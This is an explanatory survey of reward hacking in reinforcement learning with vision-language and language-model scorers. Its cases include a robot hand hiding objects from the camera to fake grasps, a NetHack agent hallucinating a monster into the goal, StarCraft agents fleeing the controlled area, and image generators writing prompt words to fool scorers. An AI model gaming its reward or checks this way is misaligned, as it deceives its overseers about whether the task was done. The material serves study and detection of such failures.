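# Finding reward hacking by watching agent videos and reading generated samples

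## How language and vision-language models give rewards, and why people check the results by eye

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. For most of the field's history, a programmer wrote the reward as a formula or people rated the system's behaviour. Since the early 2020s, researchers have increasingly used a pretrained model instead, either a language model that grades text or a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text. These models make mistakes, and training can teach the system to repeat behaviour that they wrongly reward. For example, a robot can learn to get the full reward for opening a drawer without opening it. Where nothing else measures success, researchers look for such cases by watching videos of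 the system at work and reading what it writes.

### The training loop

The thing under training is the policy, a rule (in practice a neural network) that picks the next action from what it currently observes. A robot's policy outputs motor commands. A language model is also a policy, with words as its actions. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and it leaves a record: a video, a log of states or a text. The learning algorithm uses a batch of these attempts to adjust the policy, then collects more. Its aim is to raise the expected total reward, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write as

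$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At intervals, the training program saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, so that researchers can later see how the policy behaved at that point.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot for 10 million steps per task, in rollouts of 100 steps each, and saved a checkpoint every 128,000 steps. One training run therefore produced 100,000 rollouts and 78 checkpoints.

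The formula for $V^\pi$ contains no description of the task, so whatever the designer wants has to reach the policy through $r_t$. The scorer is the model whose output is used as $r_t$.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

The scorer in the humanoid study was CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned images pushed matching pairs to point in similar directions. Rocamonde and colleagues took the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as the reward:

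$$R(s)=\cos\theta_s=\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}_s}{\|\mathbf{t}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_s\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is the embedding of the sentence describing the task, $\mathbf{v}_s$ is the embedding of the simulator's image of state $s$, and $\theta_s$ is the angle between them.

To reward a simulated robot for matching the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", the program encodes the sentence once, before training. The policy then moves the robot, the simulator renders a frame, and the image network encodes the frame. The program computes the reward by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both vectors. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the sentence is (1, 0), a frame of the robot standing is (0.6, 0.8) and a frame of it crouching low is (0.8, 0.6). Standing earns 0.6 and crouching earns 0.8, so the algorithm pushes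 the policy towards crouching. Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

Much of what an embedding encodes has nothing to do with kneeling: the floor, the lighting, the fact that the figure is a robot. An optional correction uses a second, neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the task sentence, the neutral sentence and the frame, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The corrected reward is

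$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

With $\alpha=0$ the reward is the plain cosine, because $\|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2 = 2-2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length 1. With $\alpha=1$ the reward depends only on the frame's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The correction helped small CLIP models most, and with the largest one the robot learned to kneel without it.

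Both formulas score each frame separately, by its appearance. Neither tests whether the knees touch the floor or whether the robot is about to topple. Changing how the frames looked greatly affected the results. A human rater counted 36% of kneeling rollouts as successes when training used the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the experimenters also moved the camera.

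### Scorers that output a mark

Early versions of the method used CLIP similarity. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for robots, and the recent ones mostly build on generative vision-language models, which produce text and so can answer questions about a video.

RoboReward is a reward model in current use. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, to take a task instruction and a video of the whole attempt and return a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, a 4 means it misses a single minor requirement, and a 5 means it meets every requirement. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built Robometer on a smaller model from the same family. It takes eight video frames and estimates the progress and probability of success at each one. Given two videos,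 it also predicts which shows the better attempt.

A simpler option is to ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about whether a rollout succeeded. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model answering this way was too optimistic, and therefore counts a rollout as a success only when the model's probability for "yes" exceeds 0.8. On 40 hand-labeled rollouts, this stricter rule produced far fewer false successes.

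The choice of scorer makes a large difference to how well the robot learns. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel, starting from a policy that succeeded 5% of the time. Training raised the success rate to 75% when a person gave the rewards, 50% when RoboReward did, and 10% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, did.

### Scorers that grade text

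When the policy is itself a language model, the scorer is usually another language model with a marking scheme. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a common form. Each prompt comes with $K$ criteria, such as "well-organized", each with a weight $w_k$. The scorer decides whether the response meets each one ($s_k=1$) or not ($s_k=0$), and the reward is the weighted share met:

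$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A language model can also reward a robot or a game-playing agent if something first describes events in words. The dungeon game NetHack prints a message when something happens, and *Motif* (2023) turned a language model's preferences between these messages into a reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) used a more direct prompt, which had the model label each message as helpful or unhelpful for making progress.

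Robots don't print messages, so *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write the description. One call narrates the video without seeing the instruction, and a separate call scores the narration against an explicit statement of what success would look like. The calls are separate because a model that knows the instruction tends to assume that the robot followed it. Given a video of a robot folding a shirt and told that the robot was "unfolding the shirt", GPT-5.3 wrote a small program that rewarded pixel changes between frames, which meant it rewarded motion. Separating the calls makes the score depend on the narration, so any event the model invents or leaves out there directly affects the reward.

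### Reward hacking and false positive rewards

All these scorers are proxies for an objective that the designer cannot write down. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the true objective $r^\star$ and the proxy used in training $\tilde r$. They say reward hacking happens when training shifts the policy towards outputs that score high on $\tilde r$ while $r^\star$ gets worse. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

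Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the score of a language-model judge into parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

$B$ represents the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers or self-praise, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Hacking is a period of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

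Both definitions concern averages, which can hide reward hacking in individual rollouts. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against Robometer to open a drawer. Simulator records showed that true success rose, but so did the share of rollouts that opened the wrong drawer. Under both definitions, this would not count as reward hacking. Somebody watching the videos needs a definition that applies to a single rollout: reward hacking is gaining reward from the scorer in a way that does not achieve the intended task.

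The scoring error behind this reward hacking is the false positive reward, a high score for a rollout or sample that fails the task. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) are stricter and count any positive reward for an attempt that does not satisfy the instruction. They trace many such errors to cosine similarity itself. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their embeddings can be close together even though the outcomes differ. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can get a good score just for picking up the tool.

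The opposite error, a low score for a success, does less harm. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly corrupted a correct reward and found that performance dropped sharply as false positives increased, while false negatives were much more tolerable. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives are worse because an agent that gets credit for a step it hasn't completed is further from the goal than its reward indicates, and must eventually go back and complete the step.

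A false positive is a fact about one score. It becomes reward hacking when the policy produces that kind of failure because it pays.

### Why a rising reward curve settles nothing

Anyone running such a training job has a plot of the average score over time, and the plot normally goes up. In the notation above, it shows $r_{\text{true}}+B$ but not the two terms separately. A rise of 10 points could come from a 10-point improvement in quality, or from a 15-point increase in bias and a 5-point loss of quality.

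Yang and colleagues measured how far a training judge's scores can diverge from a stronger judge's. They trained a language model on medical questions, using an inexpensive judge, GPT-4o mini, to provide the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical prompts. The two scores rose together until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the stronger judge rated the policy lower than it had at step 240, so picking the checkpoint with the best training score would have meant picking a worse model.

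Here the problem showed up in a metric, without a reader having to notice it. But the stronger judge is also a language model with its own biases, so Yang and colleagues relied only on the two curves moving in opposite directions, not on the size of the gap. A constant bias can't cause that movement, but a bias that changes with the policy's style could. To address this, they also looked at which criteria the training judge was over-crediting and how the policy's answers had changed.

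### Three ways to check a scorer

Rocamonde and colleagues describe three ways to evaluate this kind of reward: using a ground-truth reward, a distance between reward functions, or human evaluation.

Where a task has a ground-truth reward, the simplest check is to compare results against it. CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) and MountainCar (drive a car up a hill) are standard test problems with a programmed reward. The experimenters trained policies on CLIP's score and checked the results against the programmed reward. The policies solved both tasks, although MountainCar needed more realistic textures first.

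The distance between reward functions skips training altogether. The measure they used, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two reward functions, after an adjustment that removes differences with no effect on which policy is best. Perfect agreement gives 0, no correlation about 0.71, and perfect opposition 1. When every state either is or is not a goal state, $\rho$ depends on how far CLIP's average score for goal frames exceeds its average for the rest, relative to the spread of the scores. The answer also depends on which states go into the comparison, so a strange pose that nobody included cannot count against the scorer.

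EPIC compares one reward function with another, and most of the humanoid tasks had no second reward function to use. The simulator came with a reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, but none for sitting in the lotus position, where both knees must rest on the floor facing outwards with the feet turned in. A person can easily recognise that pose, but it is awkward to write as a formula over joint positions, so someone had to watch the trained policy to find out whether it sat correctly. The team did compute EPIC distances for humanoid frames, but only after one of them had labelled the frames by hand, so that measure also relied on human judgement, at an earlier stage.

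With enough effort, a programmer could probably write a test for the lotus position. But people use scorers that take plain sentences to avoid writing a test for every task, so the tasks where these scorers are most useful tend to have no test to check the results. Rocamonde and colleagues themselves called for "independent monitoring" of policies trained this way.

Three years later, human judgment is often still the reference standard for real robots. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, had no step-by-step true reward for the robot videos they studied, so they took human ratings as the truth and measured how often three recent scorers ranked pairs of rollouts the same way as the human ratings. Guessing would agree with people on 50% of pairs. The scorers agreed on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for tool use.

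### What counts as inspection

Inspection here means a person looking at rollouts or at samples, which are the single images, videos or texts that a generative model produces. The person may or may not see the scores. For example, when Lee and colleagues built their test set, annotators saw each video with the instruction, the proposed score and another model's reasons for it, and accepted or rejected the score. Automated checks, such as a simulator counting opened drawers or a second language model reading transcripts, are not inspection, though a person can use them to decide where to look.

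The order of events therefore matters in every reported case. If a viewer with no warning notices a robot collecting reward for nothing, watching has found something the measurements missed, but if someone opens the clip because a success rate was low, watching has explained a known problem. The unopened drawer is closer to the second case. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave that rollout 5 out of 5, the kind of error Lee and colleagues call "easy for humans to catch", but they present the clip to help explain a shortfall that their benchmark and robot trials had already measured.

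## Exploits seen in videos of agents: false grasps, odd poses and rewarded failures

In one of the best-known exploits of this kind, a simulated robot hand fooled the people judging it. In 2017, researchers including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei trained the hand to grasp objects, using human judgments as the reward. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding something it had not grasped. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes about learning systems that surprised their builders.

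### A false grasp that fooled human judges

From time to time, the training program showed a person two short clips of the hand and asked which came closer to the goal. A separate network then learned a reward that would predict those choices. The standard formula for this is

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{R_a}}{e^{R_a}+e^{R_b}}$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that the person prefers clip $a$ to clip $b$, and $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips.

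The judges saw the scene from a single camera. If a real grasp and a hand held in front of the object look the same from there, the judges will choose each about half the time, and the formula fits those choices only when both behaviours earn the same reward ($R_a=R_b$). The policy then learns the easier one, which is blocking the camera's view, because that takes none of the fine motor control that grasping does. This is a framing exploit, meaning behaviour that looks successful only from the camera view the scorer receives.

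The team fixed it by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. In the passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, the team doesn't explain how it discovered the problem, so we can't count the case as a success for watching videos. If anything, it is a warning, because people watched clips throughout training and their judgments taught the hand this behavior. A reviewer who checks a vision-language model's scores using the same footage the model received can make the same mistake as the model.

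### Rewards for falling off cliffs

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari adventure game in which the player must first grab a key and escape from a room. Huang and colleagues gave their agents a written walkthrough and rewarded them when their play resembled the current instruction. They tried two scorers that used cosine similarity between embeddings. Pixl2R compared the instruction with the current frame, and ELLM- compared it with the changes over a stretch of play.

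The problem first showed in the game scores, where higher is better. Agents with these rewards scored 0.142 and 0.150, while an agent with no such help scored 0.151 and one that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations scored 0.174. To find out why, the team drew a heatmap of the room, with a circle wherever the scorer had given a reward and larger circles for larger rewards. The circles covered much of the room, including places where the agent was falling off a cliff, whereas a good scorer would have put them at the goal.

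A heatmap like this summarises many rollouts in one picture, but it needs a fixed camera view. For games without one, the team counted the steps between when the scorer gave a reward and when the agent reached the goal. In Minigrid, a game of simple coloured shapes, many rewards came late instead of early. The team attributed this to graphics unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

Huang and colleagues call the Montezuma result reward hacking. The heatmap supports a narrower claim, that the scorer rewarded falls. It doesn't show agents falling more often over the course of training because falling paid. Stronger evidence comes from what happened when they changed the reward to

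$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p\ge\hat q\}-f,\;0\big)$$

Here $p$ is the similarity score, $\hat q$ is a high threshold, and $f$ is how often the scorer has recently judged that instruction fulfilled. An instruction that seems to be fulfilled constantly therefore earns little. With this change, falls earned almost nothing, and the Pixl2R agent's score rose from 0.142 to 0.162. When the agents also had the reward for unfamiliar situations, the change raised the score from 0.176 to 0.267. The change removed many kinds of false positive at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing the reward for falling off cliffs.

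#### Why cosine similarity misses order and completion

Much of the information about sequence gets lost when a whole video becomes a single embedding. A simplified example shows how. Suppose the encoder just added up the embeddings of a video's parts. Let $\mathbf a$ stand for turning off a machine and $\mathbf b$ for repairing it, with both vectors of length 1 and at right angles. The instruction "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" becomes $\mathbf a+\mathbf b$. A video of someone doing the repair first becomes $\mathbf b+\mathbf a$, which is the same vector, so the dangerous order gets a perfect cosine of 1. A video that stops after the first step gets

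$$\frac{\mathbf a\cdot(\mathbf a+\mathbf b)}{\|\mathbf a\|\,\|\mathbf a+\mathbf b\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

or 71% of the full reward for half of the job.

Real encoders do more than add, so the team tested how far the problem carries over to them. They took videos that matched their instructions and broke the match. In some tests they reversed the video or put "do not" in front of the instruction. In others they joined two videos and their two instructions, then reordered or shortened either the videos or the instructions, but not both. The scores stayed high even though the videos no longer fulfilled the instructions.

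#### Testing which kind of error does more harm

Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by taking a version of Pixl2R that made no mistakes and adding each kind of error separately. One version withheld the reward at a certain percentage of the places that deserved it. The other kept every correct reward but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the agent's final score more.

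The two scorers aren't quite comparable, because the second probably made many more errors than the first. A tenth of the whole map is much larger than a tenth of the few places that deserve a reward. But the experiment does show that small undeserved rewards can do serious damage even when every deserved reward is still given.

Huang and colleagues' theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. They treat the reward as an estimate of how valuable the agent's situation is. If the goal is worth 1 and lies $n$ steps away, the situation is worth $\gamma^n$. For an agent that has just fallen, with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward that implies 50 steps to go gives an estimated value of 0.61. If the agent really needs 150 steps, the true value is 0.22. Building on an earlier theorem, they show that overestimates like this raise the upper limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best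 possible one, while underestimates don't change that limit. The limit describes the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how much harm a particular scorer will do.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The most striking case in a game comes from *Motif*, the NetHack study. In one task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character more than five levels down in the dungeon. The environment gave 50 points when it detected the oracle next to the agent. Agents almost never get that far by chance, so the researchers added a second reward, based on a language model's preferences, to guide them.

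They fitted this reward, $r_\phi$, to choices that Llama 2, a model from Meta, made between pairs of game messages, using the same formula as for human choices above. Before training the agent, they adjusted the reward for each message $m$:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon]\;r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^\beta}$$

$N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, so an agent can't collect large rewards by repeatedly triggering the same message. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes small, unreliable rewards.

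With both rewards, the agent completed the oracle task in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without learning from human demonstrations. The researchers then inspected the agent's behavior and found that it almost never left the first level.

Instead of finding the oracle, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster containing a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player in NetHack sees monsters as other characters, so the agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually appeared as the oracle, and the environment marked the task as complete.

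A programmer had written the check that failed, which was part of the environment. But the language model's reward also contributed, because the agent learned to fight and survive from it, and agents trained only on the environment's reward never discovered the trick. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward led to acceptable behaviour by itself, but the combination did not.

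This case strongly supports inspection because the supposedly independent measure of success was itself wrong. Nobody would have reason to suspect a problem from a 30% success rate on a task where earlier methods had failed. It is less clear what "inspecting" involved, because the researchers also kept statistics on their agents' play and may have noticed the agent's shallow depth in a log before they saw it eating.

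They ran two further experiments. In one, they counted the oracle only if the agent was not hallucinating, and the agent still did well, though it succeeded less often. In the other, they reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without changing its meaning, and the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. A reviewer who had inspected only this agent would not have known that the same method could produce the original one.

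Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about an exploit his team found while training agents to fight small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Rewards were rising, and the team thought all was well until they looked at the agents' behaviour, which gave the first sign of a problem. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over, and it was good at winning battles. No language model was involved, but anyone relying on a model's scores can also see a rising curve and have no other warning.

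### Robots that get full marks for unfinished work

Current robot scorers can fail in simpler ways. Lee and colleagues show three rollouts from a real robot arm that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored wrongly. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the gripper came down to the right of the drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed. It gave the same score to one that ended with the toy monkey still hanging in the gripper above the towel. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a rollout in which the arm did open the drawer.

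The team then asked the same model to describe each video in detail. It described the scenery correctly, including a can labelled "Green Beans". But it also described the gripper closing around the handle of the unopened drawer and dragging the box along, and it said the monkey was resting on the towel. Its description of the successful rollout ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers the usual course of such a task from partial evidence. That is plausible, but the descriptions and scores came from separate requests, so the descriptions are only indirect evidence of how the model arrived at its scores.

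These three clips show scoring errors, but they don't show that a policy learned to exploit them. Training with this scorer raised success at opening the drawer from 10% to 45% over 20 trials, so the arm was learning the real task to some extent, although training with human rewards raised it to 90%. On the monkey task, success barely rose. If the arm had learned that hovering earned reward, it would have hovered more often as training went on, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often it hovered.

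The problem from 2017 also recurs in the monkey clip. Lee and colleagues describe the toy as "obviously hovering" in one place and call the final frame ambiguous in another. People as well as models can find it hard to judge from one camera whether a toy is touching a towel.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence of a learned exploit. The team trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and fit it in place, and used a vision-language model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Across five training runs, the reward from the model rose while the true success rate stayed at zero. In an example sequence, the model's output indicated success before the task was complete, and the team found that this often happened as soon as the arm had picked up the object. A policy can collect that reward without learning the harder step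 of fitting the nut in place.

The team discovered this by comparing the model's reward with the simulator's true reward, which they had hidden from the policy, so nobody had to spot it in a video. On a physical robot with no such signal, they would have had only the rising reward curve. Watching a few rollouts would probably have revealed the problem in this case, because a nut still in the gripper is easy to see.

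The scorer was making the same kind of mistake before any training began. For a similar task, putting a can in its place, Gumbsch and colleagues cut expert demonstrations into clips that ended at every possible moment. The model recognised all of the completed attempts, but it also reported success for 26.1% of the clips that ended too early. They then had a second model rewrite the instruction again and again, and kept each new version that improved

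$$\text{TNR}+0.01\times\text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the scorer rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. TPR has a tiny weight, so avoiding false positives matters far more than recognising every success. With the best instruction, the scorer had no false positives on these clips but missed 31.2% of the real successes.

Policies trained with the rewritten instructions generally did better. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the new instruction led to about the same success rate as a hand-written test of success. This supports the view that false positives had been holding the policies back. Some of the new instructions were oddly worded. One called a blue stick a "red stick", apparently because that matched how the model perceived the scene, so someone who checked the scorer by reading its prompt would have "corrected" a phrase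 that was helping.

### Generated videos of robots

In some recent work the policy is a video generator, which produces a video of a robot carrying out a task from a starting image and an instruction. No robot moves, so there is no physical result to check. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained such generators using two general-purpose video scorers, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards fluctuated within a narrow range and the videos hardly improved. The team then reviewed the videos alongside their scores and identified four patterns that they call reward hacking.

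| Instruction | Problem in the video | Score that Li and colleagues highlight | Other scores for the same video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a red can and a silver can to opposite sides of a tray | Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides physical defects | Visual quality 0.79 out of 1 | Motion quality 0.56, match with text 0.35 |
| Hold a sofa cushion and adjust it slightly | Little or no movement | Match with text 2.76 out of 5 | Physics 3.47, style 2.71 |
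| Move a green object towards a tray in a workshop | Simplified background | Visual quality 0.80 out of 1 | Motion quality 0.38, match with text 0.76 |
| Open a cardboard tissue box with both arms | Physically impossible events | Physics 3 out of 5 | Match with text 1, style 2 |

The four problems are worth looking for in any generated video, but the scores are weak evidence of hacking. A score of 2.76 out of 5 is not high, and the scorer gave the tissue box video the lowest mark for matching the instruction, so it detected a problem. The cushion example is also weak because the prompt asks for one arm to make "slight adjustments" while the other stays still, so a video with very little movement nearly does what was asked.

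The training curves also don't fit reward hacking well. If the generator had learned to exploit its scorer, its rewards should have risen over time, but they stayed roughly flat. The highlighted scores look more like ordinary scoring errors, which the team found when they watched the videos after seeing disappointing numbers.

Li and colleagues also collected 60 clips in which the robot failed or the outcome could not be seen. Both scorers gave all of them positive scores, but a scale that starts at 1 gives a positive score to anything. The team's own scorer lists the requirements of the task, looks for evidence of each in the video, and gives zero if the evidence shows failure or if something essential can't be seen. It gave positive scores to 48 of the 60 clips without the rule for giving zero, and to none with it. The team had used these clips while developing the scorer, and an automatic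 process rather than people had labeled them, so the scorer could do worse on new videos.

### Odd poses

A scorer that compares single frames with a sentence can be exploited in another way. A simulated humanoid might twist itself into a shape that looks like "kneeling" from the camera's side but absurd from any other. A strange pose on video does not prove an exploit, though. When some of their humanoids failed to learn the requested pose, Rocamonde and colleagues blamed the limits of CLIP and did not describe the robots as exploiting it. If a scorer gives nearly the same score to right and wrong poses, the policy has little to learn from and may end up in an odd pose for no particular reason. In an exploit, the odd pose would score at least as high as the correct one.

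A viewer could easily misjudge such a case, as with a humanoid that Dharna and colleagues describe. Its designers wanted to find as many different ways of moving forward as possible, and they sorted these by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Simulators normally end an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low, but the designers removed that rule to see what would happen. The robot fell over at once and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. The designers had assumed that no robot could move forward without its feet ever touching the ground.

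No vision-language model was involved, and it is debatable whether this was an exploit. The search rewarded new ways of moving, and the robot found one, though someone who expected walking would call the rollout a failure. The near-zero contact figures for both feet would have been enough to mark the rollout as unusual, but they don't show that the robot was using its hips, which is visible only in a video.

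## Exploits seen in generated images and text: written labels, visual artifacts and empty answers

Image generators can also gain reward without producing what the prompt asks for, and one of the earliest published cases involved counting. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of 50 steps. They treated each step as an action and rewarded only the finished picture.

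### A number written instead of drawn

To reward pictures that matched their prompts, the team combined two existing models:

1. Stable Diffusion draws a picture for a prompt, such as "a dolphin riding a bike".
2. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, receives the picture with the question "what is happening in this image?" and writes a short description.
3. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compares the description with the prompt.

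BERTScore turns each word into an embedding. For every word in the prompt, it finds the most similar word in the description, and then it averages those similarities:

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$ are the embeddings of the prompt's words and $\mathbf{y}_j$ are those of the description's words, all scaled to length 1.

Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA describes the picture as "eight turtles". "Turtles" matches perfectly and scores 1. The closest match for "six" is "eight", with a similarity of perhaps 0.8, so the reward is 0.9. If LLaVA writes "six turtles", the reward is 1. The training program rescaled the rewards for each prompt using their average and spread, so even this 0.1 gap could have a large effect on the generator.

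Stable Diffusion has difficulty drawing exactly six turtles, so the generator got LLaVA to report the right number by writing it in the picture, which was easier. In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. This is a typographic attack, meaning text inside an image that makes a vision-language model misread what the image shows. The formula only checks that each prompt word has a match, so LLaVA could also mention the writing without lowering the score.

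Black and colleagues say they observed this behaviour, and they give example images rather than a measure of counting accuracy. People therefore probably saw the exploit before it showed up in any measurement. The exploit already had a name, because other researchers had described typographic attacks in 2021.

Their second example, which used no vision-language model, rewarded pictures of animals for being hard to compress, so a larger JPEG file earned a higher reward. JPEG compresses smooth areas well and random noise poorly. The generator added sharp edges and fine noise until the animals disappeared and only noise was left. The file sizes were accurate, but the reward did not depend on whether a picture contained an animal, so nobody could tell from the reward that the animals had gone.

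The team knew of no general way to prevent this. They looked through the checkpoints by hand and took their sample images from the last one before the pictures deteriorated. This kind of selection matters when judging a training method from published samples.

In another experiment, they trained the generator on ImageReward, a scorer that predicts which pictures people will prefer, and tracked a separate score for visual appeal. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the visual appeal score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, a warning sign of reward hacking.

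### Garish colours, extra limbs and merged bodies

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different scorers affect the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that can interpret and generate images, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards. During training they tracked eight scores, including those used as rewards, and looked at the images.

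| Reward | What it measures | What happened to the other scores | What the images looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Visual appeal rose, but correct objects and match with the prompt got worse | Vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds the requested objects | Predicted preference, visual appeal and image quality fell | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
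| ORM | Match with the prompt, according to a fine-tuned vision-language model | Predicted preference, visual appeal and image quality fell | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both of the above | Smaller but steadier gains | Still over-saturated |

The plots for HPS stop at step 1,200 because the scores collapsed soon afterwards.

The scores and the images agree fairly well here. A scorer that rates bright pictures highly produced bright pictures, and an object detector produced pictures with little in them besides objects. Inspecting the images also revealed a problem that none of the eight scores was designed to measure. With all four rewards, the images often contained malformed things, such as impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

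Hong and colleagues tested whether scorers penalise such flaws, using 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, and people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. Random guessing would pick the clean image in about 101 pairs, give or take 14. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108. MANIQA, which is meant to measure image quality, scored the flawed image higher in 122. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, which makes sense for a detector, because it checks whether a cow is present, not whether it has the right number of legs. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, with 133 correct choices and 7 ties.

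This is good evidence that training with these scorers does little to discourage malformed images, but weaker evidence that the generator learned to produce them. On a separate benchmark, where GPT-4o graded the images, the smaller version of Janus-Pro scored 0.36 for realism before training and between 0.41 and 0.48 after training with any of the four rewards. The larger version started at 0.55 and fell to 0.47 with HPS and 0.52 with Grounding DINO, but rose with the other two rewards. At least for the smaller model, the scorers may have failed to detect flaws that were already there before training. Checking this by eye would require images from the generator before this training, made with the same prompts.

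Human ratings support the idea that training on a reward can improve one aspect of an image and worsen another. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training. Training on PickScore, another predictor of human preference, made the images more attractive but lowered their quality. Training on a reward for legible text made the images match the prompt better but look less attractive.

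Mao and colleagues also noticed that many good reference images got low scores from existing scorers. They turned this into a warning sign:

$$\bar r_{\text{gen}}>\bar r_{\text{ref}}$$

In one study, researchers suspected reward hacking and retrained the scorer when the average reward for generated images exceeded the average for high-quality reference images. This rule is easy to apply, but it can raise a false alarm if the generated images really are better than the references, which came from another image generator.

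### Pictures that are easier for the scorer to read

An exploit similar to the written turtles appears in vector graphics. An SVG file is code that lists the shapes and text in a drawing, so a language model can write one. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes a model that raised a CLIP-based reward by putting the words of the prompt into the drawing, which is much easier for a model that writes code than drawing the scene. The fix was to remove the text elements from the file before scoring it. This prevents the simplest form of the exploit, although a model could still draw letters out of lines and curves.

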